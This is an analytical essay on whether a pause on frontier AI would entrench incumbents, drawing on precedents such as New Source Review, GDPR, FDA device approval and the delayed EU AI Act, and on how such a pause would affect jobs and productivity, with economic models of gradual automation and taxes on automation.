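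An exemption can also discourage a company from improving its plants. Power companies that modernised an old plant risked losing its exemption. Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, found that companies invested less in the plants at risk when officials enforced this condition more strictly, with no discernible effect on emissions. The rules for new equipment also sometimes applied to technology that was already clean. Stavins cites an estimate that removing the last of the pollution from efficient turbines supplying both heat and power cost more than $25,000 a ton, at least 25 times as much as reductions available at existing sources.

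### Compliance costs and small firms

A rule that applies to every firm can still favour large ones. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, has applied to companies of every size since May 2018. But legal advice and new software cost small firms more relative to their size, and customers may feel safer with a well-known supplier.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. One week after enforcement began, websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15% for visitors in the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, equivalent to a rise from 2,000 to 2,340 on the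 Herfindahl-Hirschman index.

Google did especially well. Garrett Johnson told the trade publication AdExchanger that when vendors competed head-to-head for a place on a website, Google's advertising manager won 98.9% of the time. Yet Google and Facebook also lost business because websites were using fewer vendors. Both had a larger share of a smaller market, so the rise in concentration does not prove that they would have chosen the rule.

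The effect was also mostly temporary. By the end of 2018, overall vendor use and concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, although the change persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators were watching most closely. Only the advertising result is much evidence of entrenchment, because entrenchment has to last. Even there, the researchers counted the websites that used each vendor, not the vendor's revenue. Many websites outside the law's reach also cut back on vendors, which makes it harder to know what would have happened without the law.

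Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, report much larger effects on entry. Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019, they found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of demand and entry, they estimated that the law reduced consumers' benefit from apps by about a third in the long run, not counting the value of better privacy.

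The loss of a third of all apps was probably less serious than it sounds, because many of them may have had few users. The drop in new apps may matter more. If one new app in a thousand becomes popular and nobody can predict which one, halving the number of new apps from a million to 500,000 also halves the number of popular ones, from 1,000 to 500. Established apps would then face fewer serious challengers for years, even if every app that left the store was worthless.

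But a response from the University of Oxford (2022) argues that the study probably overestimates exits because it has no control group and omits an important variable. Other changes in the app store could explain some of the exits. For example, in August 2018 Google began requiring new apps to support recent versions of Android, which may also have reduced entry. Both GDPR studies find effects in a plausible direction, but neither shows that large firms became permanently more profitable.

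### Slow approval for the first of a kind

By contrast, requiring approval before sale can cost the pioneer more than the firms that follow. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern compared US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval times for the first high-risk medical devices in new categories with those for later entrants. Pioneers waited 34% longer, a difference of 7.2 months, which implies about 21 months for a follower and 28 for a pioneer. She estimated that a delay of this length costs at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market.

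Approval times fell when the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device, which suggests that much of the pioneer's extra wait came from uncertainty about what evidence the agency wanted. The novelty of the technology had little to do with the wait. The pioneer had to help establish what evidence was needed, and its competitors then benefited from knowing it.

Small firms did not necessarily gain from this. Stern found that they were less likely to be pioneers in new categories, perhaps because they lacked the money to wait for approval. A large company can survive seven months without sales from a new product, or let another firm go first and follow it. Her results are therefore consistent with approval rules hurting whichever firm is technically ahead while still favouring firms with money. However, her study covers only devices that won approval, so it misses companies that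 gave up, and the firms that went first may have differed from followers in ways that also affected their approval times. In contrast, earlier research on drugs found that early entrants got approval faster.

Evidence from deregulation supports Stern's point about small firms. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared types of device for which the FDA relaxed its rules with types for which it did not. Deregulation increased both the quantity and the quality of new technology, most of all among smaller firms and those with less experience of regulation. More firms entered, and the prices of procedures that used the devices fell. But the FDA chose established types of device, presumably because it understood their risks, so the findings are much weaker evidence about the first version of a dangerous technology.

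### Limits on research money

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research to cell lines that already existed. Scientists could still study newer lines with private or state money, but they had to keep that work separate from anything the federal government had paid for. This could mean building a second laboratory with its own equipment, which a rich university could afford more easily than a poor one.

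Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect through scientific papers that built on the field's founding discoveries. They used difference-in-differences, comparing the change in American output with the change elsewhere, and stem-cell research with comparable work in other fields. This removes trends that affected both groups alike. After the decision, American output was 35% to 40% below the expected level, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. The later recovery came from researchers at elite American institutions and those with partners abroad.

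The pattern fits a common worry that people with money and contacts get around restrictions on research while everyone else waits. The exemption for existing cell lines also helped the institutions that owned them, such as WiCell, which is linked to the University of Wisconsin. But the study counts papers, which are a poor guide to who later profits from a discovery, and it does not show that the elite institutions permanently kept a larger share of the field.

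Besides imposing restrictions, the decision allowed the first federal funding for this research, as Furman and colleagues note in an earlier version of their paper. The 35% to 40% gap is therefore measured against what American scientists might have been expected to produce, given their strength in biology, and not against a period of unrestricted federal funding. Foreign governments were increasing their support in the same years, which could account for part of the gap.

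### A halt that sheltered a rival technology

When a government stops a new technology, it may protect the companies that make the existing alternatives. The European Union approved no new genetically modified (GM) crops from late 1998 until May 2004. Some GM crops resist insects, so farmers who plant them need less insecticide. The agricultural economist Justus Wesseler notes that this hurts the agrochemical industry and benefits the companies that own the rights to the seeds. Zilberman, Graff and colleagues (2015), in *The Political Economy of Biotechnology*, also see conflicting interests behind the strong resistance to GM crops. On this account, European pesticide makers had a reason to welcome the halt.

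This case is at best suggestive evidence that the halt protected pesticide makers. They had a reason to welcome it, but that does not show that they caused it or profited from it. Their interests were less clear than the theory suggests, because the largest ones also sold GM seeds. Bt11, the insect-resistant sweet maize whose approval ended the halt, belonged to the Swiss company Syngenta, one of the world's biggest pesticide makers. Other GM crops tolerate a particular weedkiller and increase its sales at the expense of competing ones, so a company could lose on insecticides and gain on weedkillers. To show that the halt protected the industry, a researcher would have to estimate what pesticide makers would have earned in Europe if farmers had been free to plant these crops, and separate that from the effects of crop prices, weather and consumers' distaste for GM food.

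The EU's halt on approving GM crops is more informative about how long a temporary halt can last. Approvals resumed in 2004, but political opposition continued. The developers of an insect-resistant maize known as 1507 applied for permission to grow it in the EU in 2001, and governments were still arguing about it in 2014. European farmers now grow only one GM crop commercially, another insect-resistant maize called MON 810, which the EU approved in 1998, before the halt began. GM varieties now cover 93% of the maize area and 96% of the soybean area in the United States, but less than 1% of the maize area and none of the soybean area in the EU. Companies moved research elsewhere, and in 2012 the German chemical maker BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina.

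Public opposition might have kept GM crops out of Europe even without a halt in approvals. But the six-year halt gave companies little reason to develop varieties for European farmers, so fewer farmers and investors had a stake in ending the restrictions.

### When the rules themselves are late

In a more recent case, Europe's AI Act, lawmakers delayed the regulation rather than the product. The Act, which became law in 2024, sets its heaviest duties for uses of AI it classes as high-risk, such as analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Companies that sell such systems must manage their risks, document how they work and make human oversight possible. These duties were to begin on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk uses.

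Businesses in many industries asked for a delay. In June 2025, CCIA Europe, a lobby group whose members include Google and Meta, called for a pause, as did Sweden's prime minister. In July, more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, refused at first but proposed a delay in November. More than a hundred civil-society groups opposed the wider package of changes to digital law that included the delay. They worried that people would have to wait longer for protection against automated decisions about matters such as jobs and credit.

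The coalition included established companies that mostly use AI (Airbus and Mercedes-Benz), a leading lab (Google) and a follower (Mistral), so its members are hard to sort into incumbents and challengers. For each of them, the duties would either cost money or make suppliers' products more expensive.

They also argued, with good reason, that the technical standards for the Act did not exist yet. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide to the law's timetable that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and another in August. Without standards, small companies had to guess what the law required, whereas large ones could pay lawyers to interpret it, so in that respect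 the delay may have helped small firms more.

EU governments gave their final approval on June 29, 2026, according to the legal-services company HaystackID. The amendments took effect on July 27, six days before the old deadline. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now begin on December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, on August 2, 2028. The amendments also added prohibitions and gave the EU's AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026) from the American law firm Orrick. The separate duties on developers of general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025, stayed in force. The postponement therefore helped companies that sell or use AI for hiring and lending more than it helped the leading labs in their main business.

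The 16-month delay also extended a form of grandfathering. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers significantly change the design, so a later date lets more products qualify. (Systems meant for public authorities must comply eventually.) A company that starts selling a CV-screening system in November 2027 can continue without meeting the new requirements, but a competitor that launches a similar one in January 2028 has to meet them. The first company also has a reason not to redesign its system, much as American power companies had a reason not to modernise exempt boilers.

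A late postponement also disadvantages firms that prepared on time. They had already paid for compliance when competitors that had done nothing were given another 16 months. If companies expect extensions, fewer will prepare early for the next deadline and more will need an extension.

By December 2026 the new timetable had been in force for only four months, too short a time to judge how companies had used it. The standards bodies had published one standard, on quality management, in October and were still working on the rest. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only gained time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and would have preferred reducing those duties to postponing them. Supporters of strict rules could make the same complaint about the delay,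 because it doesn't help anyone prepare if the standards are late again.

### What a frontier pause would share with these cases

| Earlier case | What a frontier pause would share with it | What would be different |
|---|---|---|
| New Source Review | Existing models would stay in use for longer because nothing better could replace them | The owners of the existing models are also the firms most eager to build new ones |
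| GDPR | Tests and paperwork would have costs that do not shrink with the size of the firm | Most AI proposals exempt small firms or those well behind the frontier |
| Medical-device approval | The first model with a new ability would face the greatest uncertainty | A follower could learn from the leader's model as well as from its approval |
| Stem-cell funding limits | Firms with foreign sites or special access could work around gaps in the rule | A cap would cover privately funded work too |
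| Europe's halt on GM crops | A temporary stop could outlast its original purpose | The leading labs already sell the most obvious substitute, today's models |
| AI Act postponement | The timetable could depend on standards that nobody has finished | Extra time would go to society before a new product arrives, not to companies already selling one |

The most important difference between these rules and a cap on frontier capability is that the cap would stop the leading labs first. New Source Review spared existing boilers, the stem-cell policy spared existing cell lines, and GDPR was easier on firms that could spread its costs over more sales. Stern's medical devices are a closer precedent than coal boilers, because there too the leading firm waited longest. They also suggest that the followers that benefit may be large companies that can afford to wait, which describes Meta better than a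 start-up.

Lawmakers could remove this difference by basing the rule on release dates. If every model released after January 1 needed three months of testing, and the leader had released its best model in December, a follower four months behind would finish an equally capable model in April but could not sell it until July. The follower's delay in reaching customers would grow from four months to seven, although its model would be no more dangerous than the one already on sale. A rule that applied the same test to every model above a given level of capability, including those already on the market, would avoid this.

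The coal exemption was valuable for decades because boilers last for decades. Exempting a frontier model would normally bring its owner little benefit, because a frontier model usually falls behind within months. But if the same rule also stopped everyone from releasing anything better, the December model would remain among the best available, and its exemption would be valuable for as long as the pause lasted.

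## Whether a pause would leave society with today's AI and its job losses

During a pause, the AI models already on sale would keep doing work that people used to be paid for. Some critics think that today's AI is good enough to replace workers but not good enough to make everyone much richer, and that a pause would therefore keep the job losses and delay the wealth that would make up for them.

The claim depends on three premises. The first is that businesses would keep adopting existing AI during the pause. The second is that workers lose more from this AI than people gain from cheaper or better products. The third is that the AI held back by the pause would bring people gains that exceed workers' losses.

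Even if all three are true, businesses would have adopted today's AI without a pause, so the pause would not be the original cause of the job losses. A pause can make workers worse off only by depriving them of benefits that better AI would have brought, or by making existing AI spread faster.

### Why the size of the saving matters

*Automation and New Tasks* (2019), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, describes two effects of automation on the demand for labour. Demand falls when machines take over tasks that people did, which is the displacement effect. Demand rises elsewhere because automation lowers costs and leaves people with more to spend, which is the productivity effect. Automation is "so-so" when it displaces workers but barely lowers costs, so its productivity effect is small.

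Suppose a task costs $100 when a person does it. An AI system that does it for $95 removes $100 in wages and saves $5 that customers or shareholders can spend on something else. A system that does it for $20 removes the same wages but saves $80. How much the savings help workers depends on what people buy with them.

| | AI costs 95 | AI costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Wages removed | 100 | 100 |
| Income freed | 5 | 80 |
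| New wages if 60% of the freed income pays for human work | 3 | 48 |
| New wages if 10% of it does | 0.5 | 8 |

If people spend the money on restaurant meals and home repairs, the cheaper system replaces almost half of the lost wages and the so-so system almost none. If shareholders spend it on more computing, workers do badly either way. (The table leaves out the wages of people who make the chips and run the data centres.)

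Even 48 is less than 100, so wages recover fully only if the saving creates more work of a kind that people still do. Suppose the task is half of a service that costs 200, and a person must still do the other half. AI that does the task for 95 cuts the price of the service to 195, and AI that does it for 20 cuts the price to 120. If halving the price would quadruple sales, total wages fall from 200 to 105 with the more expensive AI but rise to 278 with the cheaper one. If halving the price would only double sales, total wages fall to 103 with the more expensive AI and 167 with the cheaper one.

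In some businesses, customers buy little more when automation makes workers more productive. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four checkout kiosks and one employee to watch them. Output per worker rises, but shoppers buy about as many groceries as before, so the shop has no new work for the other three cashiers.

### Cheaper AI and broader AI

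So the critics have a point if better AI only does the same work for less money. But better models usually do more kinds of work too. If a new model could also do the other half of the service for 20, the price would fall to 40 and wages would fall to zero, however many people bought the service. Customers would gain a lot, but the workers would have to look for jobs in an economy with fewer tasks left for people.

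A pause at the frontier mainly prevents AI from taking on new kinds of work, but existing abilities can still get cheaper. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Stewart (2026) writes in *The Epoch Brief* that such prices are falling faster than those of any earlier transformative technology. If the cost of 95 in the example were all for computing, another tenfold fall over about two years would bring it below 10 without any advance at the frontier.

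How far the price of AI would keep falling during a pause depends on the rule. Some of the fall comes from newly trained small models that match older large ones. Developers could go on training these under a cap on capability, but not under a ban on all training. A cap might therefore do nearly the opposite of what critics fear, by giving workers more of the productivity effect from tasks they have already lost while they lose fewer new ones.

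The exception is AI that costs a lot because it makes mistakes. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, model a firm's choice by adding up everything it must pay for an acceptable result:

cost = (price of computing × computing needed) + (hourly wage × hours of checking and correction).

Suppose a firm replaces work that cost 100 in wages with AI that costs 95, made up of 35 for computing and 60 for a person who checks the output. Making computing ten times cheaper would reduce the total only to 63.5. To cut this to 13.5, the firm would need a more reliable model that requires only 10 in checking, and a pause might delay that model. But AI that requires 60 in checking also displaces less paid work, since it removes only 40 in wages. The more reliable model would free another 50 in income and remove another 50 in wages.

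Few people who expect AI to improve quickly defend the premise that better AI would reverse the damage. Tawil sorts the debate about AI and jobs into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace much white-collar labour within about a decade, the "patient" expect gradual change over several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more work than it destroys. To support their claim, the critics must be as pessimistic as the alarmed about present AI and as optimistic as the excited about its successors. Amodei, whom Tawil places among the alarmed, thinks AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and doubts that new jobs will fully make up for the losses. He also expects abundance, but it would reach displaced workers mainly through ownership or government transfers, not wages.

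### How far existing AI has spread

Estimates of how many businesses use AI range from about a quarter to nearly nine in ten. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that they measure different things. The consultancy McKinsey got the highest figure by asking 1,719 people, over a third of them at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, whether their organisation regularly used AI for anything. The payments company Ramp found that 55.9% of the American businesses in its sample paid for an AI product in September 2026.

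The US Census Bureau's survey is the best guide to ordinary firms because it covers employers of every size. Esposito and Zhang report that 17% of them were using AI in November 2025, when the bureau broadened its question to cover any business function, and 24% by October 2026. If the share kept rising at that pace through a two-year pause, it would reach about 39%. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison calculated from the same survey that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49.

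Workers have adopted AI faster than their employers. A survey cited by Esposito and Zhang found that 45% of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs by the second quarter of 2026. That was seven years after GPT-2, which they treat as the first usable product. The internet took about as long to reach that level, and the personal computer took sixteen years. But most people use AI lightly. In August, Gallup found that 53% of employees used it at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and only 16% every day.

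AI is still used lightly, so it seems likely to keep spreading during a pause, as the claim assumes. But the light use also weakens the rest of the claim. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose views the essay *Lab vs. Life* summarises, think AI's economic effects will lag decades behind its invention because firms and institutions change slowly. If they are right, the models withheld during a two-year pause would have made few people richer in those two years anyway.

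### Whether a pause would speed up the spread

In Gan's model of the race, labs put half of their computing power into capability research, so using those chips to serve customers instead would roughly double what they could sell. Capacity has recently grown by more than that in a year without a pause. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li estimates how much work the world's AI chips can do running agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. By Li's estimate, that capacity grew 4.6 times in a year, which means it doubled about every five and a half months. Raw computing power grew 2.6 times, but agents also depend on memory speed.

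The leading labs also have only part of the world's AI compute, as the title of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* indicates. If they had a third of it and used half of that for research, releasing their research chips would increase the capacity available for everything else by a fifth. Ordinary growth in the supply of compute would add as much in about six weeks.

A pause would free chips from training, and AI companies would probably find customers for the extra capacity at first. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that, if current trends continue, a compute shortage will raise the price of the most capable models and push everyday users towards cheaper ones. The freed chips would ease that shortage and might speed up adoption a little.

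Over a longer period, demand may matter more than supply. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that the hardware due within two years could run today's best models for as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees work. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. If only a fifth of the hardware served customers, the range would still be 28 million to 140 million. These figures count hours of operation and don't adjust for the quality of the work. Li and Bye also warn that the industry could have more agents than anyone wants to pay for.

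A pause would also change how businesses plan. A firm that expects a much better model next spring has reason to put off rebuilding its claims department around this year's. If it knew that nothing better was coming for two years, it could recover the cost of rebuilding before the model became obsolete. Firms that have found today's models unreliable, though, would have nothing new to try. Nobody has measured which effect would be stronger, but the possibility that a pause would encourage firms to build today's models into their work is a better reason to expect faster job losses than the computing power it would free.

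### What existing AI has done to jobs

So far the job losses are hard to find in national figures. The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 million and 5 million American employees each month. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, employment rose by about 4%.

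Young workers have done worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations (the top two-fifths) and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment in the exposed occupations is now 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a 15% gap a year earlier. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers have mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines are in occupations where people use AI mainly to do tasks for them, while employment has been flat or rising where they use it mainly to help with their own work.

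Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they adjust for education, some of it predates ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference. Their sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, few of them very small. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes borrowing costs a less likely explanation.

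Job advertisements show a similar pattern. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites figures from the job site Indeed showing that American entry-level postings fell by 7.5% in the year to May 2026, while senior postings rose. People with at least ten years' experience sent 30% of the applications for entry-level jobs, so new graduates face stiffer competition.

Studies of whole industries find little evidence that AI has reduced employment. Esposito and Zhang, who work for micro1, a company that recruits experts to train AI models, compared 72 American industries up to the first quarter of 2026. Establishments that were already operating before ChatGPT lost 1.1 percentage points more employment for each additional standard deviation of exposure to language models. The standard error was 1.9 points, so the difference could easily be chance. They also cite a Danish study of official records that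 found no effect on earnings or hours two years after adoption and ruled out effects larger than 2%. But they point out that the early stages of a slow displacement would look the same in payroll data as no displacement.

Most employers report that AI has not changed how many people they employ. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, cites a Census Bureau survey conducted between November 2025 and February 2026. Over the previous six months, AI had increased employment at 2.3% of firms, reduced it at 2.0% and made no difference at 95.7%. These percentages count firms rather than jobs, so a firm that cut a thousand jobs counts the same as a firm that added one.

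### What it has done to productivity

The critics' argument also depends on the benefits of today's AI being small, and the evidence supports them better on this point. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity over three years, and as many reported none on employment. Employees were more positive in a Gallup poll in May, in which 65% of those in organisations with AI thought it had made them more productive. Both groups could be right, because finishing a report an hour early raises a firm's output only if the employee does something useful with the hour.

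The same executives expect AI to raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, increase output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, or seven jobs at a firm with 1,000 staff. This roughly fits the pattern of so-so automation, but on a very small scale. The executives' own employees, however, expect AI to add jobs.

Call centres show how larger productivity gains can still eliminate jobs. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour, and novices improved by much more. With a 15% gain, about 87 agents can do the work of 100. This early assistant only helped agents, and a current model that answers customers by itself could reduce the number further. Few people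 will contact a help desk more often because it has become cheaper to run, so the agents' prospects depend on demand for other kinds of work.

There are early signs of such demand. Esposito and Zhang cite two studies that found 10% to 20% more new businesses in industries where AI can do more of the work of starting a firm. New firms have often created jobs that nobody foresaw, and in 2018 about 60% of American workers held jobs whose titles did not exist in 1940. But Esposito and Zhang do not yet find more hiring at new establishments in the industries most exposed to AI.

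These findings do not show that the harm from job losses caused by today's AI outweighs its benefits. Young people in occupations exposed to AI have probably lost some opportunities, though how many is uncertain, and the measured gains to everyone else are still modest.

### How much better tools could add

A model's usefulness depends on the software around it. It can do little for an insurer until it can read the claims database, apply the firm's rules and pass difficult cases to the right person. In a study published in 2024, researchers from OpenAI and two other institutions estimated the share of American jobs in which at least half of the tasks could be done in half the time or less. The share was about 1.8% with GPT-4 and a simple interface, and just over 46% with the same model and the additional software that developers had built or were likely to build.

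Those figures are judgements about what is technically possible, and Tawil treats such estimates as an upper limit. But current models are far stronger than GPT-4. Tawil reports that expert judges rated work by GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as good as or better than a professional's in 83% of cases. The tasks take people about seven hours on average.

The economist Jason Furman, who ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama, argues in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that about ten people with today's AI could do most of what his staff of roughly 35 did. This is a former manager's guess, and he acknowledges that many friends and former colleagues reacted badly to an earlier version of it. He also distinguishes reproducing the council's past work from deciding what it should do in future. With the same productivity, a government could keep all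 35 people and ask for more and better advice.

Electricity is an encouraging precedent for getting more from an existing technology. Factory owners at first used electric motors to drive the same shafts and belts that their steam engines had driven, and they gained little. They gained more after redesigning their buildings and production lines, which took decades. If AI follows the same course, much of what makes it so-so today may be how firms use it, and they could fix that during a pause.

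Integrating AI into businesses would still harm some workers. Software that lets a model settle an insurance claim without help raises the insurer's productivity and eliminates the clerk's job. During a pause, AI would still become cheaper and more useful each year, and job losses would grow along with the benefits.

### What remains when a pause ends

A pause would lock something in only if its effects lasted after it ended. People forgo income while they wait for better models, but that loss stops growing when the models arrive. If a new model would free 75 more a year on some task, a two-year pause costs 150. After the pause, a firm could switch models fairly easily, because the new one can often use the same database connections and software.

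Esposito and Zhang's simulations suggest that displacement can also fade after the technology stops improving. In their model, AI becomes 50% more efficient and new projects become easier to start, then nothing improves further. If the efficiency gain comes all at once, paid working hours fall by 4.6% and real wages by about 9%. Hours return to their old level after about three years, as established firms expand and new products reach the market. By year 15, they are 0.3% above that level. If the efficiency gain is spread over seven years, hours never fall by more than about 0.2%.

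Hours worked recover in the model without any better AI, which counts against the idea that a pause would leave society stuck with the job losses. But Esposito and Zhang had to choose many of the model's numbers, and under a different assumption about how people trade income for leisure, hours are still 0.5% below their old level after 15 years. The model also has a single representative household that does all the work and owns all the firms, so it cannot show some people losing jobs while others collect the profits before hours recover.

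Young workers could be affected longest. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found in 2012 that Canadians who graduated in a recession started out earning about 9% less, and that the loss took around ten years to disappear. If a pause encouraged firms to automate junior work sooner, some graduates would still have lower earnings long after it ended. Employers might also be short of experienced staff later because they had hired fewer juniors. The same risk exists without a pause, and newer models might then automate senior jobs as well.

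## The economic case for automating gradually

In Esposito and Zhang's simulations, the same improvement in AI did far less harm when it arrived over seven years than all at once. This difference is the starting point of the strongest economic argument for slowing AI down. People who lose their jobs to machines need time to find other work, retrain or reach retirement. They can't buy insurance against the loss, and banks rarely lend against a salary that someone hopes to earn in a new career.

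### The same job losses over two years or ten

Suppose AI will eliminate 100,000 jobs, and up to 20,000 of the people who lose them can move into new work each year. Old and new jobs both pay $60,000 a year, which is also the value of what each worker produces. AI can do each old job for $20,000 a year. The table compares output minus the cost of the AI at different speeds of automation.

| Jobs disappear over | Total years of unemployment | Wages lost to unemployment | Savings from AI forgone, compared with 2 years | Total output, compared with 2 years |
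|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 150,000 | $9 billion | None | Same |
| 4 years | 50,000 | $3 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion higher |
| 5 years | None | None | $6 billion | $3 billion higher |
| 10 years | None | None | $16 billion | $7 billion lower |

If the jobs disappear over two years, 50,000 people a year lose their work and only 20,000 a year find new jobs. By the end of the second year 60,000 are unemployed, and the last of them finds a job at the end of the fifth. If the jobs disappear over ten years, everyone can move to a new job straight away. But customers and shareholders then wait an average of four years longer for each saving of $40,000 a year. This delay costs them $16 billion, which is more than the $9 billion that workers keep.

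Five years is the best of the four because jobs disappear exactly as fast as people can move. At any faster pace, firms pay for AI to do work that idle people could have done, while a slower pace keeps people in jobs that AI could do when other employers could use them. With so-so automation, where the AI costs $40,000 instead of $20,000, even the ten-year version produces $1 billion more than the two-year one.

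The result depends heavily on how many people can move each year. If only 5,000 could, the two-year version would cause 900,000 years of unemployment and the ten-year version 500,000.

### A temporary tax while people change jobs

Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, ask how a government should respond when a technology eventually benefits everyone but harms some workers first. In their model, machines become able to do certain groups of jobs, at a cost that falls over time. Workers in those groups keep their jobs until they move to other work, but their wages fall to the cost of the machine, including any tax on it. Each year a fixed share of them move to other jobs, where wages are rising, so the unlucky ones wait many years.

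A tax on the machines props up wages for those still waiting. The best rate is

τ = Σ (W/M) × (χ/χ̄ − 1) × (−ε),

summed over all groups of workers. W is a group's total wages and M is spending on the machines. The ratio χ/χ̄ compares the social value of giving that group another dollar with the average for everyone, and ε is the percentage change in the group's wages when the use of machines rises by 1%. Suppose the affected workers' wages add up to four times the spending on machines, a dollar is worth 10% more to them than to the average person, and 1% more machines cuts their wages by 0.2%. They then add 4 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 8 percentage points, to the tax. As people leave the group, W shrinks and the tax falls towards zero.

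Lehr and Restrepo fit the model to the automation of routine office, sales, factory and transport jobs in the United States from the mid-1980s. Americans who held such jobs in 1985 had 16% slower wage growth over the next 22 years than similar workers in other jobs. The model matches that figure if 2.7% of the affected workers leave for other jobs each year, far fewer than in the example above.

The best tax on automation starts at between 7% and 16%, depending on how well workers can borrow and share risks, and then declines. Without the tax, automation makes the affected workers 1% to 3% worse off over their lives and everyone else about 8% better off. The tax improves the affected workers' position by 2 to 4 percentage points, enough to turn their loss into a gain, and reduces everyone else's gain by 1 to 2 points. If workers can save, the best policy blocks automation entirely for about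 five years. This has the same effect as announcing the technology early and promising not to deploy it yet, so that people can build up savings and start moving to other work.

The tax keeps wages higher in declining occupations, which gives people less reason to leave them. Lehr and Restrepo find that, given this effect, the government should phase the tax out faster and in some cases later subsidise the machines. Existing income taxes and benefits also cushion some of the loss, so the best tax is smaller and ends sooner.

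### Workers who cannot borrow

Lehr and Restrepo's argument depends on giving extra weight to people who are worse off. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2024) arrive at a similar policy for a government that is indifferent to inequality. In their model, workers also change occupation slowly, and they cannot borrow while they do.

Suppose a displaced worker lives on $30,000 a year now and expects to live on $50,000 a year in five years. If the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to what she spends, $1 today is worth as much to her as $1.67 in five years. A firm that discounts the future at 2% a year treats $1 today as equal to $1.10 in five years. She would give up a good deal of later income to keep her wages now, but no lender will make that trade with her, and the firm has no reason to consider her finances when it decides how fast to automate.

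Beraja and Zorzi show that a little less automation can make displaced workers better off without hurting anyone else if

∫₀ᵀ e^(−ρt) × [u′(a(t))/u′(a(T)) − u′(n(t))/u′(n(T))] × g(t) dt > 0.

Here a(t) and n(t) are what workers in automated and other occupations spend at time t, and u′ is the value of an extra dollar at that level of spending. T is the date when people stop leaving the automated occupation, ρ is the rate at which they discount the future, and g(t) is the income they gain at time t from the reduction in automation. The bracket measures how much more urgently displaced workers need money early. If they could borrow freely, both the bracket and the whole expression would be zero. To leave nobody worse off, the government must also slow workers' moves into other occupations, because newcomers push down wages there.

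The calibrated version leaves out that second policy, so some people do lose. It too covers American routine jobs, starting in 1980. The best tax on investment in automation starts at about 5%, rises to between 6.5% and 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25. With the tax, automation takes 22 years to get halfway, rather than 16. Displaced workers gain the equivalent of 0.80% more consumption, other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. The overall gain is 0.20%. It was 4% in Beraja and Zorzi's 2022 draft, so the estimate is evidently sensitive to the model's details.

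Beraja and Zorzi themselves give a reason why the case for slowing automation may be weaker for AI. Robots and automated checkouts displace people on low and middle incomes, who often have few savings, whereas AI that processes language tends to affect better-paid people, who can borrow more easily.

### Older workers and new entrants

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017, revised 2020) assumes that people choose between routine and non-routine work before they start their careers and cannot switch later. In its model, "robots" are any equipment that replaces routine workers and makes non-routine workers more productive.

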